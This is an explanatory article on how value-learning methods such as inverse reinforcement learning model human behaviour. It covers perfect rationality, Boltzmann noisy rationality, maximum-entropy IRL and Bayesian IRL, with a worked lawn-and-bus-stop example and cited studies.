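# Human models in value learning: perfect rationality, random error, teaching and systematic bias

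## Why learning what someone wants requires a model of how they act

Value learning is the part of artificial intelligence research in which a machine works out what people want from what they do. Its best-known technique is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and the machine learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. In IRL, the machine, called the learner, instead observes a person's behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it.

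Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) exists because reward functions are hard to write. Chess has an obvious one: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of IRL and its older counterpart in economics, mentions cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as tasks for which nobody has a comparable rule. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

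A trip does not show those weights directly. A driver who takes the slow road along a lake may like the view, or may never have heard of the bypass, and the right recommendation for the next trip depends on which is true. To infer the preference from the trip, the learner needs an assumption about how drivers' preferences lead to the routes they take. This assumption is a human model, which many papers call a behavioural model or a planner.

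### The host and the potato chips

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who has absent-mindedly eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. If people eat what they want to eat, the host should refill the bowl. But the guest may be reaching for each chip before thinking about it and hoping that somebody will move the bowl, in which case a refill makes things worse. Watching the guest empty ten more bowls would not help the host decide, because both explanations predict it.

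Kleinberg and his co-authors turn the second account into a model of people browsing online. Each item may appeal to an impulsive "system 1", in which case the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. If it doesn't, a reflective "system 2" decides whether to stay. Without system 1, longer sessions would mean happier users, but with it, a site can lengthen sessions while users get less out of them by system 2's standards. The modellers chose to treat system 2's preferences as the real ones, which is reasonable, but no amount of browsing data could have shown which system's preferences to treat that way.

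Social media companies face the host's problem on a large scale, since many of them rank posts by predicted engagement (likes, replies, time spent) and so treat engagement as a sign of what users want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this assumption in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) by surveying 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets from each user's engagement ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about every tweet in random order. The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking had picked.

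A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests where the misreading comes from. It asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values. Posts from the accounts these people followed matched their values fairly well (an average rank correlation of 0.302), while the values that the algorithm amplified ran slightly against them (−0.150). Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that users agreed with. This was much less true of replies, and Democrats tended to reply to posts they disagreed with. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, yet X's ranking may weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The researchers say the idea that people reply to what annoys them and are shown more of it as a result still needs a direct test. Michael Bernstein, the senior author, describes the suspected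 error in Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), saying that people engage out of both agreement and anger, and "the platforms misinterpret it all as a kind of desire for more".

Asking people what they want does not remove the need for a model of how they act. Answering a survey is also behaviour, and taking the answers at face value means adopting a human model in which people accurately report what they want.

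### Describing a decision

To state a human model exactly, we need a way to write down the decision the person faces. All the definitions will use one small example, adapted from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) with a bus stop added. A person stands at the corner of a lawn and wants to reach a bus stop on the far side. They can cross the grass or take the pavement beside it, and both routes are equally quick.

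The standard description is a Markov decision process (MDP). It lists the states the person can be in (at the corner, on the grass, on the pavement, at the bus stop) and the actions open to them in each state. For every state and action, it gives the probability of each next state. In the walk, every step goes where the person intends, so these probabilities are all 0 or 1. On an icy morning, a step towards the pavement might end on the grass one time in ten. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the person got there. The last two parts of an MDP are a reward function and a discount factor.

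The reward function, r(s, a), gives the number of points for taking action a in state s. Suppose the step that reaches the bus stop earns 10 points and stepping onto the pavement earns 0. Stepping onto the grass earns 0 points if walking there is allowed and loses 2 if it is not.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always take the pavement" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin at the corner".

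The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the 10 points at the bus stop are worth 9 to someone one step further away and 8.1 to someone two steps further.

The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward that a person can expect from taking the action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The Bellman equation defines it in terms of itself, one step later:

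Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the states the person might end up in. We calculate Q-values backwards, starting with the last step to the bus stop, which has a Q-value of 10. At the corner, the pavement has a Q-value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The grass also has a Q-value of 9 if walking on it is allowed, and −2 + 9 = 7 if it is not. The bus stop contributes 9 to both routes, so they differ only in the penalty for walking on the grass, which is 0 or 2 points.

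Q-values measure how good each action would be, and a human model links those values to what the person does. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes behaviour as the result of a planning algorithm that takes in a reward function and outputs a policy. To infer the reward function from the policy it observes, the learner has to know or assume something about the planning algorithm.

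The model must also include what the person knows. The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a cafe that has already closed. A learner that assumes people know the opening hours would conclude that this person wanted a walk.

### Bayes' rule applied to behaviour

The usual way to reason from behaviour back to reward is Bayes' rule:

P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

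The last term is the prior, the probability the learner gives each candidate reward function before observing anything. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability of the observed behaviour if that reward function were the true one. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the probabilities of all the candidates add up to 1 (hence the sign ∝, "proportional to") gives the posterior, the learner's revised probability for each candidate. Ramachandran and Amir brought this approach to IRL in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combining prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions.

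The human model supplies the likelihood. It maps a reward function to a policy, which gives the probability of the action at each step, and the likelihood of a sequence of actions is the product of those probabilities. Two learners who start with the same prior and observe the same behaviour can reach different posteriors only if their human models differ.

In the lawn example, the learner has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. It knows that the pavement is always fine, that the routes are equally quick, and that walking on the grass carries a 2-point penalty if it is not allowed. This penalty matches the experiment Milli and Dragan analysed, where coloured tiles deducted either 0 or 2 points. The learner's prior is 1/2 for each possibility. Then it sees the person take the pavement.

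Because the prior is even, it cancels, and Bayes' rule reduces to a ratio:

P(not allowed | pavement) / P(allowed | pavement) = P(pavement | not allowed) / P(pavement | allowed)

How much the learner can learn from the walk depends on the two probabilities on the right: how often this person would take the pavement if the grass were off limits, and how often if it were fine. These numbers come from the human model, not from the walk itself, and each model gives its own pair. If a model makes them equal, the learner has found out nothing from the walk, and the further apart they are, the more it should conclude.

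People seem to reason about one another in roughly this way. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants predicted the choices of artificial agents whose preferences the experimenters had set. A Bayesian model described the participants' predictions better than the non-Bayesian alternatives did.

### What the learner observes, and what it may assume

A walk to the bus stop is a demonstration, in which the person does the task and the learner watches. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) surveys other kinds of feedback that researchers use. In a comparison, the person picks the better of two courses of action, such as a route over the grass and one along the pavement. In a correction, the person pushes a robot that is already moving, perhaps to steer it away from the edge of the lawn. The person can also press a stop button. The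 learner can apply Bayes' rule to all of these behaviours, provided it has a likelihood for each, such as the probability of a given push or press of the button if the grass is allowed.

Researchers have tried four main assumptions about where the likelihood comes from. The first IRL algorithms, in 2000, assumed perfect rationality, meaning that a person always takes an action with the highest Q-value. Noisy rationality, which entered IRL in 2007, is the assumption that people make random mistakes, with bad mistakes rarer than slight ones. In 2015 researchers began to model systematic biases, which are errors that lean in a predictable direction. Shah and colleagues' paper gives the example of a graduate student who allows a month for two weeks' writing and still misses the deadline. The fourth assumption, which dates from 2016, is that people who know a machine is learning from them choose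 their actions to teach it.

### Copying people and finding out what they want

How much a wrong human model matters depends on what the inferred reward is for. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two aims. One is imitation, where the reward function is only a means of getting a machine to behave as the person did, so it need not match the person's real motives as long as the behaviour is right. The other is to find out what the person wants, which requires the reward itself to be right.

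In the lawn example, a learner that only has to copy can keep taking the pavement, so a mistaken belief about the grass does no harm until workmen dig up the pavement. Then a learner that wrongly believes the grass is off limits makes a long, needless detour, while one that wrongly believes the grass is fine to walk on tramples somebody's new lawn.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that an observer can copy someone's choices well without being able to learn their reward. The paper considers a person who is still discovering their own tastes, such as a film viewer who samples several genres before settling on thrillers. It assumes only that the viewer has "no regret", meaning that their average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer that always recommends the viewer's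 last choice has a total loss at most 1 greater than the limit on the viewer's own. But for any method of estimating the reward, there is some no-regret viewer for whom the average error does not shrink towards zero. For example, someone who likes thrillers best and watches nothing else has no regret whether they find comedies nearly as good or unbearable, and their viewing history is the same in both cases.

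A stronger human model gives a much better result in the same paper. If the viewer's choices settle into noisy rationality, the viewer will still sometimes pick a comedy by mistake, and how often this happens measures how much worse comedies are. An observer can use those frequencies to estimate the rewards themselves, up to a constant that it must fix in advance. The estimate depends on the assumption about mistakes, so if real viewers pick comedies for some other reason, such as a friend visiting, it will be precise but wrong.

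Copying people's behaviour is much safer than inferring what they want, but it gives little guidance in conditions that nobody has lived through. Rawat and Rust give the example of Danish car tax. Denmark has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world, and the rate has varied too little for anyone to predict from past sales what a lower one would do. A group of economists estimated what car owners wanted from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed how people with those preferences would behave under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher one on petrol, would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The calculation depends on the owners' preferences, and estimating those requires a sufficiently accurate human model.

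Checking a model's predictions is a weak safeguard, because a model can predict what a person will do and still be wrong about what they want. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A learner that takes this person to want cigarettes will predict tomorrow's smoking very well. If it then relies on those predictions to help the person, it will keep supplying cigarettes.

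## From 2000: assuming people choose perfectly

Value learning took the assumption of perfect rationality from control engineering. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed what he called the inverse problem of optimal control theory. A control law is a fixed rule for steering a system, such as how far an autopilot turns the rudder for each degree off course. Engineers usually started with a performance index, a formula that scores the system's behaviour, and worked out which control law scored best. Kalman instead started with a control law and asked how to find every performance index that would make it the best.

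Kalman solved the problem for linear systems with one control variable and quadratic indices. A stable control law is optimal for some index of this kind exactly when its "return difference" has an absolute value of at least 1 at every frequency, which roughly means that the feedback never amplifies a disturbance. Some stable control laws fail this test, so the assumption that a controller is optimising something can be false in this setting. Boyd and colleagues treated the general linear-quadratic case in 1994, according to lecture slides from McGill University (2024).

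Economists had a similar idea, revealed preference, which goes back to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938. If shoppers buy the best thing they can afford, a shopper who buys apples when pears were just as affordable shows that they prefer apples. Skalse and Abate describe IRL as roughly the same idea.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell brought the problem into machine learning in 1998. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Adams, Cody and Beling, 2022) recounts that he asked which reward function an agent is optimising, given its behaviour in varying circumstances, measurements of the information it receives and a model of its environment. Asking what the agent is optimising assumes that it is perfectly rational. Russell offered no algorithm, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that he had already noticed that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the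 reward. Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms in 2000.

### The condition for a finite problem

Ng and Russell considered an MDP with finitely many states and attached the rewards to states rather than to actions. Call whatever the person does in each state a₁. Ng and Russell proved that this behaviour is optimal if and only if every other action a satisfies the following condition, given here as in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field:

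(P_a₁ − P_a) (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

R is the list of rewards, one for each state. P_a₁ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each current state (row) to each next state (column) when the person acts as observed. P_a is the corresponding table for the alternative action. I is the identity matrix, which has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and γ is the discount factor. The inequality must hold in every row, since each row represents a state.

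The middle part, (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹, equals the sum I + γP_a₁ + γ²P_a₁² + …, which adds up the person's discounted visits to each state over time. Multiplying it by R gives V, the value of each state to someone who carries on as observed. The first bracket compares where the person's action leads with where the alternative leads. The formula means that no other action, in any state, would lead to a better next state on average.

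Oh gives a short proof of the condition from the Bellman equation in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An optimal action maximizes R(s) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′). The reward R(s) is the same for every action in the state, so it cancels, and dividing by γ doesn't change which action is best. An optimal action is therefore one that gives the highest average value of the next state.

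On the lawn, only the corner offers a choice, so only its row matters. With the walk ending at the bus stop, being on the pavement is worth R(pavement) + 0.9 × R(bus stop), and being on the grass is worth R(grass) + 0.9 × R(bus stop). If the person takes the pavement, the condition reduces to

R(pavement) ≥ R(grass)

The bus stop has dropped out. Both routes end there, so the walk would look the same if the person dreaded the bus.

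### Too many answers

Many reward functions pass this test. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the simplest one, a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal because nothing the person does changes the reward. Scaling produces more, since a penalty of 200 points for walking on the grass explains the walk as well as a penalty of 2.

If rewards can attach to actions, any fixed habit is optimal for the reward function that gives 1 point for following the habit and 0 for anything else. A learner that assumes perfect rationality could therefore conclude that the graduate student who misses the deadline wanted to miss it. Unlike with Kalman's controllers, people's behaviour in a finite MDP can never disprove the assumption of perfect rationality, unless the learner limits which reward functions it considers. The problem with constant rewards is less general because,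 as *Reward identification in inverse reinforcement learning* notes, they cannot explain every behaviour in models where choice is partly random.

Ng and Russell's way of picking one answer was to prefer rewards that make the person's behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. This is the maximum-margin rule. Among the reward functions that satisfy the condition, the learner looks for the one that maximises

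Σ [Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, next-best action)] − λ · Σ |R(s)|

Both sums run over the states. The first adds up the margins by which the observed action is better than the next-best action. The second is a penalty for large rewards, and λ sets its weight. A cap on the size of each reward stops the margins from growing without limit. The problem is a linear program, a type of optimisation that computers solve efficiently. Raising λ produces simpler solutions, with nonzero rewards in only a few states.

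In the lawn example, with a cap of 10 points, the margin at the corner is 0.9 × (R(pavement) − R(grass)). Each point added to the pavement or taken from the grass therefore raises the margin by 0.9 and the penalty by λ. If λ is below 0.9, the rule assigns 10 to the pavement, −10 to the grass and 0 to the bus stop, which describes a person who loves pavements and has no interest in catching a bus. If λ is above 0.9, the rule assigns zero everywhere, which is the solution it was meant to avoid.

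So the margin rule selects a reward by convention, without new evidence about the person. This amounts to using a prior. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Ramachandran and Amir that the maximum-margin answer is the most probable reward for a Bayesian learner who expects most rewards to be near zero. That expectation is reasonable for a task with a single goal, but in the lawn example it led the learner to the wrong goal.

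More recent work often keeps all the rewards that explain the behaviour, which Lazzati and Metelli call the feasible set. Different rewards in this set can make different behaviour optimal in a new environment, so Lazzati and Metelli propose a criterion for choosing a policy there.

### Matching performance without finding the reward

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng found a way to make much of this ambiguity harmless. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, such as which lane a car is in and whether it has just hit something. The learner knows the features but not the weights, w.

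For any policy π, let μ(π) be the list of discounted feature totals that the policy produces on average. The policy's value is w · μ(π), the sum of the totals, each multiplied by its weight. If the learner finds a policy whose totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's, the two policies differ in value by at most ε, for any weights whose absolute values sum to no more than 1. The learner can therefore do about as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's weights, without knowing those weights.

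The search alternates between guessing a reward and planning for it. The learner starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the expert outscores it by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to a list, and looks for new weights under which the expert outscores every policy on the list. The search stops when no weights put the expert more than ε ahead. At that point, some mixture of the listed policies comes within ε of the expert's totals. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

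They tested the method on a simulated motorway. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, which ranged from avoiding collisions to hitting as many cars as possible, and the learner reproduced every style. The reward weights it found mostly made sense, but the theory gives no guarantees about them. For the style of staying in the middle lane and ignoring all other cars, the learned reward gave collisions a small positive weight.

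The method also assumes less about the expert than Ng and Russell's condition does. Abbeel and Ng describe the expert as "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to maximise the reward, and they guarantee performance only relative to the expert's own. If a person strays onto the grass by mistake on one walk in ten, a learner that matches the totals exactly will also be on the grass one time in ten, without having to explain the mistake. But the guarantee holds only in the environment where the expert performed, so it no longer applies once workmen dig up the pavement.

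### What one walk reveals

To learn what the person wants, the learner has to infer the reward from the person's actions. Assuming perfect rationality has severe consequences for this inference, because the likelihood in Bayes' rule is then zero for any action with less than the highest Q-value.

On the lawn, a perfect chooser takes the pavement with probability 1 if the grass is off limits (9 against 7). If the grass is allowed, the two routes tie. Suppose that people break ties evenly, so that the probability of the pavement is then 0.5. Starting from even odds, the learner that sees the person take the pavement calculates

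P(allowed | pavement) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3

A second walk on the pavement lowers this probability to 1/5, and after ten walks it is 1/1025. Then the person, reading a message on their phone, takes one step onto the grass. A perfect chooser would never do that if the grass were off limits, so the probability that it is allowed becomes 1. The learner has ruled out the truth, which is that the grass is off limits, and no number of later walks on the pavement can correct this, because any likelihood multiplied by zero is zero.

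Considering more reward functions does not help much. If a person takes the pavement on Monday and the grass on Tuesday, a learner that assumes both choices were perfect must infer that the person values the two routes equally. If someone has tried every action in every state, it must infer that they are indifferent to everything. Ordinary variation in human behaviour therefore pushes the learner towards a reward function under which no choice matters.

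The figure of 1/3 depends on how people choose between tied routes, as well as on perfect rationality. If they took the pavement out of habit whenever the routes were tied, the walk would give the learner no information, and the probability would stay at 1/2. If they always took the grass when it was allowed, a single walk on the pavement would prove that the grass was forbidden. Skalse and Abate therefore consider only which of several equally good actions a perfect chooser picks, not how often the person picks each one.

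A perfect chooser, like the film viewer who watches only thrillers, also reveals nothing about how they rank the options they pass over. If there is also a muddy track and the person always takes the pavement, the learner cannot tell whether they would rather cross the grass or the mud, however many walks it observes. Skalse and Abate prove that even a complete record of which actions are optimal does not determine how the person would rank all the possible policies.

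New circumstances do help, which is presumably why Russell included them in his definition. Suppose roadworks make the pavement two steps longer, so that its Q-value falls from 9 to 7.29. A perfect chooser will still take the pavement if the grass carries a 2-point penalty (7.29 against 7) but will cross the grass if it doesn't (7.29 against 9), so one walk is now enough to tell the two cases apart. With a third extra step, the pavement is worth only 6.56, and the chooser would cross the grass despite the penalty. A learner that sees the person accept two extra steps but not three can conclude that the penalty is between 1.71 and 2.44 points, without being told that it is 2.

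### Why researchers adopted the assumption and then left it

As the roadworks example shows, when people do choose perfectly, a learner that assumes so can learn a lot from a few well-chosen observations. The assumption is most plausible for a skilled person doing a simple task, and early IRL mostly dealt with such people. Abbeel and Ng also tried their method on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, with an expert whose policy was optimal. The learner came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. A program that repeated the expert's actions where it had seen them, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations.

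*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes methods of this general kind as effective and efficient at learning the cost functions that robots use to plan their movements. Adams and colleagues summarise experiments by Piot, Geist and Pietquin in which inferring a reward worked better than direct imitation when the reward was simple or the environment changed. When the reward was complicated and the environment stayed the same, however, estimating the reward often made the results worse.

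According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell listed suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later research. Such behaviour is hard to avoid in real data. A perfect chooser always does the same thing in the same state unless options are tied, but two drivers at the same junction with the same destination will often turn different ways. The model gives a record containing both turns a probability of zero, so the learner cannot use it to compare reward functions. Rawat and Rust call this problem "statistical degeneracy".

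Researchers first tried to repair the margin rule. In 2006 Ratliff and colleagues made the required margin grow with the difference between an alternative and the expert's behaviour, so the demonstration only had to beat a near-copy of itself by a little. According to Rawat and Rust, Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2010 that margin methods still assume the demonstration is clearly better than the alternatives, when real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and the features always leave out something the expert cared about. Skalse and Abate later proved that the optimality model tolerates no misspecification. By then most of the field had moved to models that give every action some probability, so that a stray step onto the grass counts as evidence but isn't conclusive.

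## From 2007: assuming people make random mistakes

The human model that most of the field moved to gives every action a probability that grows exponentially with its value:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the person and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality coefficient, β, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows without limit the person becomes perfectly rational. Researchers call this model noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality, because Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for the energies of gas molecules has the same form.

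In the lawn example, taking the pavement has a Q-value of 9 and walking on the forbidden grass has a Q-value of 7. With β = 1, the person takes the pavement with probability e⁹ / (e⁹ + e⁷) = 0.88 and walks on the grass the other 12% of the time. Only the 2-point difference matters, since adding the same amount to both values doesn't change the probabilities.

### One formula from several fields

The formula is much older than inverse reinforcement learning. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used a two-option version to rank items from paired comparisons. They gave each item a positive strength v and assumed that A beats B with probability v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)). In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed the same rule for any number of options, so that an option's probability is its share of the total strength. Setting each strength to exp(β × reward) produces the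 formula above. For two options, it simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference in reward)). Developers of language models use this form in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that this treats people's departures from the reward as random noise rather than bias.

Luce started from an axiom called independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the ratio of how often a person picks A to how often they pick B does not depend on the other options. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, explains why this leads to an exponential. Suppose the ratio depends only on the difference in value. The ratio of A to C must equal the ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C, while the differences in value add. The only increasing functions that turn sums into products are exponentials. The argument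 needs at least three options. With two, any increasing function of the difference satisfies the axiom, so the axiom does not favor the exponential form in paired comparisons.

Economists reached the formula without assuming any mistakes. In Daniel McFadden's 1973 work, people always choose the best option, but an observer can't see all their reasons. John Rust extended this work to sequences of decisions in 1987. In Rawat and Rust's account of the calculation, each action's value is Q plus a random amount that only the person knows. If these amounts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a long right tail, the person's choices follow the formula exactly, and β is 1 divided by the spread of the hidden amounts.

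The same probabilities can describe a person who makes mistakes or one who makes none. Someone who crosses forbidden grass on one walk in ten may be looking at their phone each time, or avoiding a dog on the pavement. A helpful machine would steer the distracted person back to the pavement and leave the other alone. It could not work out which person it was watching by observing more walks, unless it could also see the phone or the dog.

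Psychologists used the formula to explain how people infer one another's goals. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, proposed that an observer imagines how someone with a given goal would plan, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the person's movements. In their model, β controls how often the person leaves the best path "for unexplained reasons". They showed 16 people animations of an alien moving among obstacles towards one of three marked goals and asked how likely each goal was.

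In one model, the alien had a single fixed goal, so every detour had to be random error. This model's predictions correlated with the participants' ratings at 0.78 to 0.83, depending on β, while those of a model in which the alien could change goals correlated at 0.98. The gap was wider when another 16 people judged which goal the alien had earlier in its path. With β = 0.25, the correlation was 0.60 for the fixed-goal model and 0.95 for the changing-goal model. Allowing the goal to change improved the fit much more than adjusting the amount of noise did. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), a follow-up with three experiments, also found that models of this kind predict people's judgements well. These experiments support noisy rationality as an account of what observers assume, but they did not test whether people make errors of this kind when they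 actually walk somewhere.

### Deriving the formula from an average

There is also a derivation that needs no theory of why people depart from the best choice. Suppose the learner knows how much each option is worth and how well the person does on average, but nothing else. The principle of maximum entropy, which Edwin Jaynes applied to such problems in 1957, recommends the distribution that is as spread out as those facts permit, because any other distribution would add information the learner doesn't have. Entropy measures the spread:

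H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of option i. Entropy is zero when one option is certain and greatest when all are equally likely.

Let vᵢ be the value of option i, and suppose the person falls short of the best value by ε points on average. The learner looks for the probabilities that maximise H while meeting two conditions:

Σ pᵢ = 1 and Σ pᵢvᵢ = v_max − ε

The standard method is to attach a multiplier to each condition (λ to the first and β to the second), add the conditions to H, and set the derivative with respect to each pᵢ to zero:

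−log pᵢ − 1 + λ + βvᵢ = 0

Rearranging gives

pᵢ = exp(βvᵢ) · exp(λ − 1)

The second factor is the same for every option, and the probabilities must add up to 1, so the factor equals 1 / Σ exp(βvⱼ). Substituting this gives the formula. Because H has a single peak, the solution is a maximum.

The shortfall ε determines β unless all the options are equally good. This is because the average value rises with β at a rate equal to the variance of the values the person obtains, which is positive whenever the options differ in value. On the lawn with the grass off limits, someone who tosses a coin falls 1 point short on average and has β = 0. Someone who strays on one walk in ten falls 0.2 points short, which gives β = 1.1. A perfect chooser has no shortfall and an infinite β. A shortfall of more than 1 point would require a negative β, which describes a person who tends to pick the worse option.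 Pitis proves a similar result for sequences of decisions. In a finite MDP with discounting, the reward a noisily rational person collects never falls when β rises.

The derivation shows what to assume about a person when only their average performance is known. More information, for instance that the person cuts across the grass whenever they are late, would add a constraint and lead to a different distribution.

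### Learning from an imperfect walker

Ramachandran and Amir introduced the formula to IRL in 2007 by using it as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. They wrote α instead of β and described it as the learner's confidence in the expert's ability to choose good actions. They also assumed that the expert's policy does not change over time.

On the lawn, the learner starts from even odds as before. A person with β = 1 takes each route half the time if the grass is allowed, but strays onto it only 12% of the time if it is not. One walk therefore gives

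P(allowed | pavement) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.88) = 0.36

P(allowed | grass) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.12) = 0.81

Other values of β give different readings of the same walk:

| β | Chance of taking the pavement if the grass is off limits | P(allowed) after a walk on the pavement | P(allowed) after a walk on the grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
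| 3 | 0.998 | 0.33 | 0.995 |
| Infinite | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |

When β = 0, the learner learns nothing, because a person who chooses at random behaves the same way whatever the rules are. As β rises above 1, what the learner infers from a walk on the pavement barely changes, but a walk on the grass goes from fairly strong evidence to proof. An error in β therefore matters most when the learner sees someone do something unusual.

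A single slip no longer rules out the truth permanently, as it did for the learner that assumed perfect choice. After ten walks on the pavement, a learner that assumes β = 1 gives a probability of about 1 in 289 that the grass is allowed. If the person then steps onto the grass while reading a message, the probability rises to about 1 in 70, and three more walks on the pavement bring it below where it was before the slip.

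The formula also makes larger mistakes rarer than smaller ones. With two options and β = 1, a person makes a 1-point mistake 27% of the time, a 2-point mistake 12% of the time and a 5-point mistake 0.7% of the time. The learner can infer the strength of a preference from these frequencies because, as Rawat and Rust note, the logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities equals β times the difference between their Q-values. If someone takes the pavement on 88 walks out of 100, log(88/12) is about 2, so with β = 1 the grass is worth about 2 points less to them than the pavement. If there were also a muddy track, counting how often the person took each route would show how they rank mud against grass.

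This information comes entirely from mistakes, so careful people provide little of it. At β = 5, the person crosses the forbidden grass about once in 22,000 walks.

Ramachandran and Amir also proved that a learner uncertain about the reward loses as little as possible on average if it averages the reward functions it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities, and follows the best policy for the result. After one walk on the pavement with β = 1, the lawn learner expects a grass penalty of 0.64 × 2 = 1.28 points, so crossing the grass is worth 7.72. It would still take the pavement if roadworks made that route one step longer (8.1 points), but would cross the grass if they made the pavement route two steps longer (7.29).

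Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, using two simulated experts. One was a reinforcement learner that they stopped before it found the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. In both cases the Bayesian method recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm and produced better policies. Neither expert's errors followed the formula, so the method can tolerate some mismatch, but this was a mild test because both experts were close to optimal.

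### Choosing step by step or choosing a whole route

Ramachandran and Amir applied the formula to one action at a time, using optimal Q-values. These assume that the person will act perfectly after the current step, even though the model expects further mistakes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to whole routes instead:

P(route) ∝ exp(total reward along the route)

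Ziebart and colleagues were trying to repair Abbeel and Ng's method of matching an expert's feature totals. Many distributions over routes have the same totals, and Abbeel and Ng had no rule for choosing among them. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy. To fit the reward weights, the learner compares the totals in the demonstrations with those its current weights predict, and raises the weight of any feature that people encounter more than predicted. When the totals match, Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies.

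The two versions can give different probabilities even in a simple case. Suppose the grass is allowed and, after the first step onto it, there are two separate lines to the bus stop, each as good as the pavement. At the corner there are two equally good actions, so the step-by-step version gives the pavement a probability of 1/2 and each line across the grass 1/4. The whole-route version gives each of the three equally good routes 1/3. Ziebart and colleagues, who use a road map of this shape, object that step-by-step choice can give different probabilities to routes with the same reward, and can even make the best route less likely than a worse one. Their objection is persuasive if the three routes are distinct. If the two lines across the grass are a foot apart, 1/2 for the pavement looks more sensible.

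The whole-route version can also work one step at a time, but it needs a different measure of value. In place of the maximum in the Bellman equation, it uses a "soft" maximum:

V(s) = (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · Q(s, a))

This is always at least as large as the ordinary maximum, and it grows with the number of good options. With β = 1, having two equally good routes across the grass instead of one adds log 2, or 0.69 points, to the value of being there.

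When chance affects what happens next, weighting whole routes by their reward can give risky choices too much probability, because the routes that happen to turn out well have the highest rewards. Suppose a short cut earns 10 points half the time and nothing otherwise, while a safe route always earns 6. With β = 1, the 2008 method would give the short cut a probability of 0.96, although it earns only 5 points on average. Ziebart and colleagues acknowledged that their formula for such cases was an approximation, which assumes that chance has a limited effect on behaviour.

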